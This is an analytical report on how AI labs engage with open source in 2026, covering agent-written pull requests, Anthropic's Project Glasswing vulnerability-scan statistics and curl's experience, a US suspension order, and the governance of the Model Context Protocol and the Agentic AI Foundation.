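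Research on agents suggests a similar burden. *AIDev*, a dataset described in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), contains more than 450,000 pull requests from AI agents. Maintainers accept many of these changes, but the volume can strain review and make projects more complex. An earlier analysis, cited in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026), found that reviewers had 9.9% of agent-written methods (named blocks of code) deleted before merging, so they had to read code that was never used.

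Agents can help a great deal when the maintainer is the one directing them. *AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026) describes how Balter revived a 15-year-old plugin for the publishing system WordPress. Balter made four commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2024. In 2026 the plugin received 756 by early November, including 478 from Balter's agents. Balter read every change. Commit counts are a poor measure of value, but a project that was nearly dormant now gets regular attention, and at least one government department depends on it.

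Companies built on open source also tend to see AI as a benefit. The Linux Foundation's *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026* (2026) drew on a survey of 225 founders and business leaders. According to Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026), 72% reported a net benefit from AI and 8% a net harm. Internal productivity was the most common benefit, cited by 73%. The survey is weak evidence about the maintainers the subscriptions are meant for, because it covered businesses that sell products or services around open-source code, and AI may affect a volunteer with no staff very differently. The answers were also self-reported, and the foundation did the research with Serena, a venture capital firm.

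### Limits on outside contributions

Anyone can now produce a plausible pull request in seconds, even without understanding the project. GitHub said in February 2026 that "the cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes how GitHub responded over the year.

- By 12 February, maintainers could turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, the people they trust to change the code directly.
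- From 17 June, they could cap how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once.
- From 29 June, they could also stop outsiders from opening issues, the threads where users report bugs and ask for features.
- On 28 October, GitHub added automatic exemptions from the cap for older accounts and people whose earlier changes the project had merged.

Few large projects ban AI-written code outright. Chiang cites Open Source Says No, a website that tracks the rules of widely used projects. On 20 November, it listed 221 projects with a policy on AI contributions, of which 24 (11%) banned them. Most of the others accept AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or human review. The list covers only projects with a written policy, so the share of all projects that ban AI contributions is probably lower.

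The limits save maintainers time, but they also make it harder for projects to gain new maintainers, many of whom started out as users who reported a bug and later sent a fix. Closing issues to outsiders also excludes people who can describe a problem but can't write code. Chiang adds that the limits do little against deliberate sabotage. In the xz backdoor, one of the most serious attacks on open-source software, the malicious release came from an account that the project already trusted.

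Automated testing can also reduce maintainers' workload. The curl project, which makes a file-transfer tool, ended its cash rewards for vulnerability reports in January 2026 after a flood of poor AI-written ones, but it still lets anyone submit pull requests. No human needs to look at a pull request until it has passed about 200 automated test jobs. A small project may have far fewer tests, although AI agents could help write them.

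### Agents that rebuild open-source projects

An agent can also study an open-source program and write a new one that behaves the same way. Developers have started calling the result a "slop fork", after "fork", the term for a copy of a project that is developed separately. A licence protects the original code, so it may not apply to new code that does the same job. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) collects several cases, including one at the database company Neon, where a developer advocate rebuilt the firm's own web console in about half a day for around $100.

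The hardest legal case so far concerns chardet, a library that detects a text file's encoding. In March 2026 its maintainer rewrote it with Claude and replaced its copyleft licence with the permissive MIT licence. Mark Pilgrim, the original author, objected that the rewrite was not a clean-room implementation, meaning one made without reference to the old code. The open-source lawyer Richard Fontana saw no basis for keeping the old licence, and no court has ruled. If Fontana is right, a maintainer with a good coding agent can remove licence conditions that earlier contributors relied on when they shared their code.

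There is less evidence that rebuilding has driven projects to close their source. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source in April 2026 and left a smaller version under the MIT licence. It said it did this for security, because AI scanners make it easier for attackers to find weaknesses in public code. The makers of the drawing tool tldraw proposed hiding their tests, which an agent could use as a specification for a copy, but later described the idea as mostly a joke and never hid them. The makers of the forum software Discourse publicly rejected Cal.com's argument and kept their own code open. In the Linux Foundation's survey, companies that changed their strategy because of AI were nearly twice as likely to open more of their main product as to close it.

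Bleasel thinks that copying code was always easy and that customers pay for other things, including hosting and the maintainers' judgement. Vinext, Cloudflare's rebuild of the web framework Next.js, supports this. During Vinext's first week, one security company found 24 vulnerabilities in it. Cloudflare's agents still follow changes to Next.js every day, so the copy depends on the original team's work. The AI labs also seem to value maintainers. Anthropic bought Bun, a set of JavaScript tools with no revenue, and OpenAI announced a deal for Astral, which makes tools for Python, although both companies could have copied the code for free.

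### Is it a free trial?

Critics see the subscriptions as a way to win customers. On Hacker News, one commenter compared OpenAI's offer to a drug dealer's free first taste. Another worried that projects would adopt ways of working that they couldn't afford to continue. At the launch price, keeping the plan would cost a maintainer $2,400 a year, often for unpaid work. METR had difficulty finding developers willing to work without AI, which suggests that many would be reluctant to give it up.

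Some commenters also suspected that OpenAI wanted training data from skilled programmers. OpenAI's ordinary terms and privacy policy govern how it uses data from the programme. The maintainer of Mycli assumed that OpenAI was getting such data, but said that the company had asked for nothing else in return, "not even a link". One critic preferred OpenAI's offer to Anthropic's because Anthropic requires recipients to accept publicity.

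Applying is voluntary, and neither programme requires a project to adopt the company's tools permanently. Anthropic's offer is also less risky than the usual free trial, because people who weren't paying before return to the free plan without being billed. Code that a maintainer publishes with the model's help stays available under the project's licence. The maintainer can later move to a competitor or to an open-weight model, probably with some loss of quality.

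This defence is more convincing about the code than about the workload. A project that merges several hundred agent-written changes in six months must maintain them afterwards, perhaps without the agent. If a maintainer declines the subscription, the project will still receive AI-written code from outsiders that somebody has to review. Helpers who might share that work can't use the maintainer's account, because both companies forbid sharing. Under Anthropic's newer rules, they can apply for their own, but only if they meet a threshold or persuade the company that their project matters.

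## Project Glasswing and the search for flaws in open-source code

The free subscriptions gave maintainers models that Anthropic and OpenAI already sold to the public. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model that spring, but withheld it from general use. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model to search important software for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit.

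Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and on its *Project Glasswing* page Anthropic attributes the model's skill at security to a broader ability to understand and change complex software. The same skill could help an attacker. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that it would wait for better ones before a general release.

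### Who got access

Ten large American companies and the Linux Foundation joined Anthropic at the launch. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme. Mythos Preview's list price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the full sum would pay for the model to read 4 trillion tokens or write 800 billion. Recipients can spend the credits only on Anthropic's models. Like the free subscriptions, the credits probably cost Anthropic less than their list price. Anthropic also committed $4 million in cash. According to Zemlin, $2.5 million of this was for Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security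 Foundation, two security programmes at the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million was for the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects.

The Linux Foundation delegated arranging maintainers' free access to the model to Alpha-Omega, which contacted the lead developers of some projects. Most maintainers saw only the model's results, because Anthropic ran it on more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and sent them reports. Since 8 October, projects have also been able to sign up for regular scans through a service called OSS Scanner.

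In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. In August, it began to offer scans by Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, more widely than access to the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how business customers could have their own code scanned. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't give the model their own instructions. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects.

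### From 23,019 candidates to 97 patches

Anthropic publishes running totals for its open-source scans. In these totals, a candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude finds, before anyone has checked it. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do most of the checking. They reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainer. Other candidates go straight to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for them.

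The table compares Anthropic's first totals, published in May, with those published in November (Anthropic, 2026). Both sets cover flaws of every severity.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after review | 467 (27.1% of those confirmed) | 1,862 (31.0%) |
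| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 (6.9% of candidates) | 5,087 (13.4%) |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (90.9% of reports) | 3,635 (71.5%) |
| Patched | 97 (6.1% of reports) | 629 (12.4%) |

Maintainers had therefore patched 0.4% of all candidates by May and 1.7% by November. These percentages are a poor measure of the model's accuracy because most candidates have not yet been reviewed. The largest drop in numbers comes at the first stage, before any maintainer is involved. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 281 projects that had received reports, and the number later grew to 680.

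Anthropic's May update also gave separate figures for the most serious flaws. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these (28.2%) and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. More than a third of those checked were false alarms or less serious than the model had estimated. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14.2%). One confirmed flaw, in the cryptography library wolfSSL, could have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. Its developers have since fixed the flaw.

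In May, reviewers spent nearly all their effort on candidates that the model had rated as serious, so the 90.8% confirmation rate may not hold for the roughly 17,000 others. Anthropic also counts a finding as confirmed if the flaw is real but already known, or matters so little in practice that the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, is much more critical. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it counted only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings and called this a "staggering failure". The trade press repeated the figure, for example in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) traced it to Anthropic's public ledger, where 217 entries had the status "fixed". Anthropic counted 629 flaws for which maintainers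 have released a fix, almost three times as many. The 37,966 findings also include tens of thousands of candidates that Anthropic never reported, so maintainers could not have fixed them.

VulnCheck also pointed out that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which it took as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. The increase mainly shows that Anthropic had overcounted, because *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as two of Anthropic's own findings that turn out to be the same bug. Some other researchers did find flaws before Anthropic, though. VulnCheck had noted in June that the security company AISLE supplied a fix for a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

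VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and found evidence that attackers had used only 2 of them. This could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them in time.

### Coordinated disclosure and the patching bottleneck

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details. Immediate publication would help attackers before users could update. If researchers never published, a maintainer could ignore the report and users would not know they were at risk. The usual compromise is a 90-day deadline, which Anthropic used throughout 2026. If a patch is released sooner, researchers usually wait about 45 days after its release to publish the details, so that users can install it first.

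Anthropic's ledger lets it prove what it has found without revealing the flaw. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the code. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it produces the same code.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing the fixes, and its reports were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

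By November, the first reason no longer applied to the early reports. Even if all 629 patches belonged to the 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those reports in more than five months. Unannounced fixes and duplicates that Anthropic later removed would raise the true share, but maintainers' lack of time is clearly a large part of the problem. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged also fell from 91% to 71%, although they had had little time to answer the newest ones.

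Companies that scan their own code patch flaws faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its scanning product for businesses, customers used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the difference is mostly because companies can fix their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. AI can also write some of the patches, though somebody still has to check that each one works and breaks nothing else. Kroah-Hartman, the Linux developer, was sceptical at first but later told Zemlin that some AI-written patches were "pretty good".

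From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers less time before it shares details of flaws with defenders. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, or the release of a patch if that is sooner. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If maintainers don't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will bring in an outside coordinator and publish when the time runs out.

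One argument for the shorter limits is that keeping a flaw quiet for three months protects users less than it used to when many people have tools that can find it. But a volunteer who can patch one serious flaw in two weeks may not be able to patch ten in 30 days. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project a large batch, and generally to accept the maintainer's judgement of severity. Anthropic also states in the policy that a human has generally reviewed every report. Up to November, 63% of its reports had gone out without an outside review.

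### What happened at curl

The file-transfer tool curl shows how these reports affect a small team. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that its library runs in thirty billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions. From 2019 until this January, the project paid cash rewards through HackerOne, a website that handles vulnerability reports. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg called ending the rewards an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting". The team moved its security reports to GitHub at the same time, but soon regretted it and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026).

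Alpha-Omega offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview that spring. He accepted and signed a contract, but weeks passed and the access never came. Someone who already had access then offered to scan curl for him. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg wrote that he didn't much mind not running the model himself, since he would not have had time to try many different prompts.

The scan produced five findings, all marked as confirmed. The curl team reviewed them for a few hours and agreed that one was a low-severity vulnerability. According to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, three others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the remaining one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model "so far was primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems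 than earlier tools had.

Other developers had a different experience. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's developers at Mozilla later found and fixed 271 in a single version while testing Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Stenberg's evidence was one scan of a project that other tools had already searched thoroughly, so it can't show that Mythos Preview is no better in general. The Firefox comparison wasn't controlled, and Mozilla may have put more effort into the later search.

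The Mythos scan had not found every vulnerability in curl. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes a release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, after people across the community had searched for them. None was above medium severity. The October release fixed 22 more, and Stenberg, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), described one of them as "rather significant".

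The volume of reports exhausted the curl team, so Stenberg (2026) announced a summer break from security reports, which he called the "summer of bliss", and postponed the next release by two weeks. On 26 October, curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Only high and critical ones are still handled privately. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit flaws, but more than 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity, and the team could not keep handling them all alone.

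A curl maintainer signed the project up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner that month. On 5 November, one email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw that it warned about.

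Only 11% of the vulnerabilities the scanner reported qualified as vulnerabilities, but 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem. This difference helps explain how Anthropic can report such a high rate of confirmed findings while maintainers complain about the same reports. Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which made the 11% lower than it would have been a year earlier. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote, and he was considering leaving the service if it kept sending trivial findings.

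Stenberg says that invented, AI-written reports to curl have practically disappeared since the spring. He describes the current problem as "high volume, high quality" and thinks it is much harder to handle than the fake reports, because the project can't responsibly ignore a report that is true.

### Fewer reports and more checking

GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried to do more of the work before contacting maintainers. GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot, Codename MDASH, that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) that a Microsoft security model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then spent about two days on each project, checking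 by hand that each remaining flaw was real and working out how to fix it.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a new release. Anthropic describes its own total as fixes that maintainers have created and released, so the comparable figures are 14% of the MDASH reports and 12% of Anthropic's. The six projects, which included the image-processing tool ImageMagick and the networking library Netty, had also all received money from GitHub's security fund, so they may have been better prepared than most of Anthropic's 680.

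The pilot still suggests that careful checking saves maintainers a lot of time. An ImageMagick maintainer told the organisers that it usually took 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report. At that rate, Anthropic's 5,087 reports would take between 2,500 and 5,100 hours to read and understand. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI scanning service, also checks every finding before reporting it. Projects had fixed the flaws in 80% of the service's 120 reports. Human checking costs money, though, and limits how many projects a service can help. Anthropic calls its own human review "the rate limiting step".

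In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for this kind of work from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company and GitHub to Microsoft, so the seven donors belong to five corporate groups. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation manage the money and use it to help maintainers sort through reports and fix flaws. Alpha-Omega had previously made more than 70 grants, worth over $20 million, and has placed security experts inside open-source projects. GitHub separately added $5.5 million in credits and funding to its own fund for training maintainers, as announced in *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*.

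Grants can pay a person's salary, which usage credits can't. Anthropic's $100 million in credits was eight times as large as the joint grants, but it mostly paid for more scanning at a time when Anthropic itself considered flaws harder to fix than to find. Its August fund also consists of credits, but it is better targeted because it pays for work on patches.

### The June 2026 suspension

Access to a lent model also depends on the lender's government. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that blocked security work an attacker could also use. It limited Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A few days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's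 foreign employees. The order used export controls, which are legal limits on sharing sensitive technology with foreigners.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said this was the only way to be sure of complying. The order gave no specific reason, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find, and that the order was probably a misunderstanding. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described the order as an escalation in export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

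American maintainers lost access to the two models along with maintainers abroad. If Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality, the order would have split many open-source teams, whose members often live in different countries. Stenberg, for example, lives in Sweden and works with maintainers elsewhere. The practical damage was limited because the order named only two models that had just come out. Anthropic's other models kept working, and maintainers kept every report and patch they had already received.

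Mythos 5 was back in use by 21 August, ten weeks after the order, when Anthropic offered it for scanning business customers' code. Anthropic's announcement that day doesn't mention the order or explain how it ended, but says the company was expanding Glasswing with "partners in the U.S. Government".

Lambert and Xu cited the order a week after it took effect, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026). They argue that Anthropic and OpenAI are rapidly concentrating power through their closed models, and that open-weight models have been the only counterweight. An order like this one could not have switched off a model that maintainers had already downloaded, but it could have stopped a company from releasing the next one. Lambert and Xu were worried about that kind of rule.

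### Choosing who gets a head start

Anthropic lent Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. On 2 June, it expected many other companies to have similarly capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The six-month mark passed on 2 December 2026. The estimate doesn't cover when such models will be free to download. A head start helps only where people have used it to fix flaws, and most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in November.

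The head start probably did more for the partners. By late May they had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their own software, and they have paid staff who can fix them. Outsiders can't check those results the way they can check Anthropic's reports to open-source projects.

Fixes to open-source code help people outside Project Glasswing. When wolfSSL's developers repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries where Anthropic has no partners. This is a large advantage over lending a tool to a company that keeps its code private. It also weakens the complaint that Glasswing served only a chosen few, at least for the projects Anthropic scanned.

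Anthropic still decided which projects to scan and which organisations could run scans themselves. Its main criterion, the number of people an attack could harm, is sensible but favours large organisations. About 200 organisations had access or were about to get it when Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to such tools. A public release would have given all of them access immediately, along with every attacker. Because so many flaws were still unpatched, attackers might well have gained more than defenders in the first few months.

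That is a good argument for a delay, but not for leaving the choice to one company. When the government suspended Anthropic's models, the company asked for a process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A project not on Anthropic's list could reasonably ask Anthropic for the same.

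## The Model Context Protocol and the Agentic AI Foundation

Anthropic could end its Glasswing partners' access to the models it had lent them. Labs also give away software used with their models, and they can't take that back.

A language model by itself only turns text into text. To fix a bug or look up today's weather, it needs ordinary programs that supply the right files, carry out the actions it requests and return the results. These programs include coding agents, connectors to outside services, and software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries of ready-made code for building applications. OpenAI and Anthropic have open-sourced much of this software, but it does little until someone connects it to a model.

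### How the protocol works

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A program that offers tools or data is called an MCP server, and it can run in a data centre or on the user's laptop. Applications such as ChatGPT and Claude Code send it requests in a fixed format.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation uses a weather service as its example. Someone might ask an AI application about the weather in San Francisco.

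1. The application sends the server a request named `tools/list`. The server returns the name of each tool, a description of what it does, and the inputs it accepts. One tool is `weather_current`, which requires a location and also accepts a choice of units.
2. The application gives the model this list along with the user's question.
3. The model outputs a request for `weather_current`, with San Francisco as the location and imperial units.
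4. The application intercepts this output and sends the server a `tools/call` request with the same details.
5. The server looks up the weather and returns it as a line or two of text, such as the temperature and whether it is cloudy.
6. The application adds that text to the conversation, and the model uses it to write an answer.

The application relays all communication between the model and the server, so it can ask the user for permission before a tool spends money or deletes a file. The application communicates with the server in the same way whichever model it uses.

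### Fewer connectors to write

When it released MCP in November 2024, Anthropic said that every new data source needed its own custom connector. If ten AI applications each wanted to work with 100 services, their developers might have to write 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application needs one client (the part that sends requests) and each service needs one server, for a total of 110 pieces of software. An eleventh application can reach all 100 services by adding one client. This probably helps small developers most, because a large company would seldom write a connector just for them.

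Developers normally register an application with a service before connecting the two, but MCP can connect clients and servers with no prior relationship. Nalley (2026) warned in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that attackers can exploit this convenience to trick users into granting access. MCP's maintainers tightened the rules for granting access in July 2026.

### From Anthropic to a foundation

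David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic to solve a problem its own teams had. The first release included the specification, SDKs, and ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Competitors soon adopted it. OpenAI built ChatGPT's connectors on MCP, and Google and Microsoft added support to Gemini and Copilot.

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (Anthropic, 2025) reports more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript SDKs. Release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads at close to half a billion a month by July 2026. The later figure covers more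 programming languages, and automated systems probably inflate both download totals, but use has clearly grown a great deal.

MCP was already open source, so the transfer changed its ownership more than its availability. Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that "a protocol owned by one vendor is private property." Such a vendor could change the terms of the next version or design it to suit its own products. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademarks and told The Stack that no member can steer the projects alone.

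Nalley, who works at Amazon Web Services and chairs the foundation's board, credits the transfer with an early success, MCP Apps. OpenAI and Anthropic launched this extension in January 2026, and it lets a tool show forms and dashboards inside a conversation. But OpenAI (2025) had announced their collaboration on it a week before the foundation opened. The two companies could evidently work together on MCP while Anthropic still owned it, although they may already have known about the transfer.

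The July 2026 version of the protocol was the largest revision so far. Previously, a server often had to keep information about each client between requests, which made it awkward to spread heavy traffic over many machines. Each request now carries the information the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. The change broke some existing software. To make later changes easier, the maintainers promised to keep features working for at least 12 months after marking them for removal.

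### What the companies contributed

The foundation began with three projects. It had ten by 22 October 2026, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced four more.

| Project | Contributed by | Joined | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic | December 2025 | Connects AI applications to tools and data |
| AGENTS.md | OpenAI | December 2025 | A text file that gives coding agents a project's instructions |
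| goose | Block | December 2025 | An agent that can run on the user's own computer |
| Agent Skills | Anthropic | October 2026 | Packages instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task needs them |
| Open Responses | OpenAI | October 2026 | Gives different companies' models a common interface |
| OpenEnv | Hugging Face | October 2026 | Standardises simulated settings in which models practise tasks |
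| OpenSandbox | Alibaba | October 2026 | Runs agents and their code in isolation from other systems |

The other three are A2A, which agents use to communicate with each other, and agentgateway and Agent Router, which direct and control traffic between agents, models and tools.

AGENTS.md is the simplest of these projects. A maintainer writes a plain text file explaining how to build and test the project and which coding conventions to follow. Any compatible agent can read it, so the maintainer doesn't have to write a separate file for each company's product. More than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted it by December 2025, four months after its release, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025).

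All four October additions already existed, as *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) points out, but their governance was new. The projects in the table that help people train models came from Alibaba and Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open AI software. OpenEnv, for example, supports reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. The contributions from OpenAI and Anthropic mainly make finished models easier to use.

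### Who pays and who decides

Member companies fund the Agentic AI Foundation, and those that pay more get more influence. Platinum membership costs $350,000 and Gold costs $200,000, plus $20,000 for companies that don't already belong to the Linux Foundation. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $95,000, depending largely on their size. Approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join free as Associates but can't vote. The foundation had 190 members in May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026).

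The foundation has only eight Platinum places, and American companies took all of them at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has a guaranteed seat on the Governing Board, which sets the budget and approves new projects. Each also appoints one member of the Technical Committee, which reviews proposed projects. Gold members elect a representative to the board, and in January 2026 an executive from Shopify took that seat.

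Influence is not proportional to each membership tier's total payments. At the standard rates for Linux Foundation members, the eight Platinum members would pay $2.8 million in total, while the 18 Gold members at launch would pay $3.6 million.

The project's maintainers, not the board, control the technical content of MCP. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced that the maintainers' structure would stay the same after the transfer. Positions belong to individuals, so a company can't give one to another employee when a maintainer leaves. The Core Maintainers vote on proposed changes every two weeks. They include Nick Cooper of OpenAI and, since April 2026, Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services.

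The Lead Maintainers have more power. They appoint and remove Core Maintainers, and only they can propose changes to the Model Context Protocol governance rules. Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and a Linux Foundation company must then approve them. Soria Parra, who still works at Anthropic, was the only Lead Maintainer until Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that Den Delimarsky would join him in April. Anthropic gave up ownership, but one of its employees kept a great deal of influence. This is common in open source, where the people who know a project best often continue to run it. Competitors who strongly disagreed could develop their own version of MCP, but they would need another name and have to persuade thousands of developers to follow them.

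### Codex and Claude Code

An application can use an open protocol without being open itself. The labs' own coding agents, some of which maintainers can use for free, illustrate this. The table describes three of them as their developers released them in 2025.

| | Codex command-line tool (OpenAI) | Claude Code (Anthropic) | goose (Block) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Public | Not public | Public |
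| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Anthropic's commercial terms | Apache 2.0 |
| Models | OpenAI's by default, with settings for other providers and local models | Anthropic's Claude models | Models from many providers, or local ones |

Anyone can read the Codex tool's code to see what instructions it adds to a user's request, or when it asks permission to run a command. They can also change the tool and publish their own version. OpenAI lists both Codex and gpt-oss among its open-source efforts, but the label fits Codex better because gpt-oss is only open-weight. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex remains closed, as do the models the tool uses by default.

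Claude Code's users can use MCP servers from anyone, but they can't lawfully publish a modified version of the agent. They can, however, run it with models other than Claude. In 2025, the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek built interfaces that imitate Anthropic's, so that people could switch Claude Code to those companies' open-weight models by changing a setting. Anthropic didn't have to open anything for this, but these users still depend on Anthropic to maintain the agent.

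### The charge of lock-in

Lock-in occurs when customers stay with a supplier they would otherwise leave because switching would cost too much. In 2025, Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, accused American companies of using open-source tools to create lock-in. TechRadar's *Top US tech companies are holding developers in closed-source AI ecosystems* summarises the charge. Nvidia's Dynamo, an open program for running models across many chips, works best on Nvidia's own hardware. Ant also said that OpenAI and Google had designed their open agent frameworks for their closed models. It contrasted the two companies with Alibaba and ByteDance, which had released downloadable models.

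Ant is an affiliate of Alibaba, so it had an interest in the comparison. Its charge is also too strong for OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit, which can both run other companies' models. It is more plausible that such frameworks steer developers toward the lab's own models, because developers often keep a tool's default settings and a lab has good reason to make its framework work with its own models first.

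David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue more broadly in *Why “open” AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in 2024, that open AI can let people examine, reuse and extend a system, but openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in the industry. This is because few companies can afford the computing power, data and labour needed to build and run large models. Open development frameworks can even strengthen those companies. When outsiders build with PyTorch, which Meta developed, their work fits easily into Meta's systems, and they learn the tools that Meta's own engineers use.

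MCP brings Anthropic a similar benefit, since every new server makes Claude more useful at no cost to the company. Each server also makes competing models more useful, unlike a framework that favours one supplier. But the concern about concentration remains, because a business that can easily move from Anthropic to OpenAI still depends on a small group of companies for its best models.

### When companies join open projects

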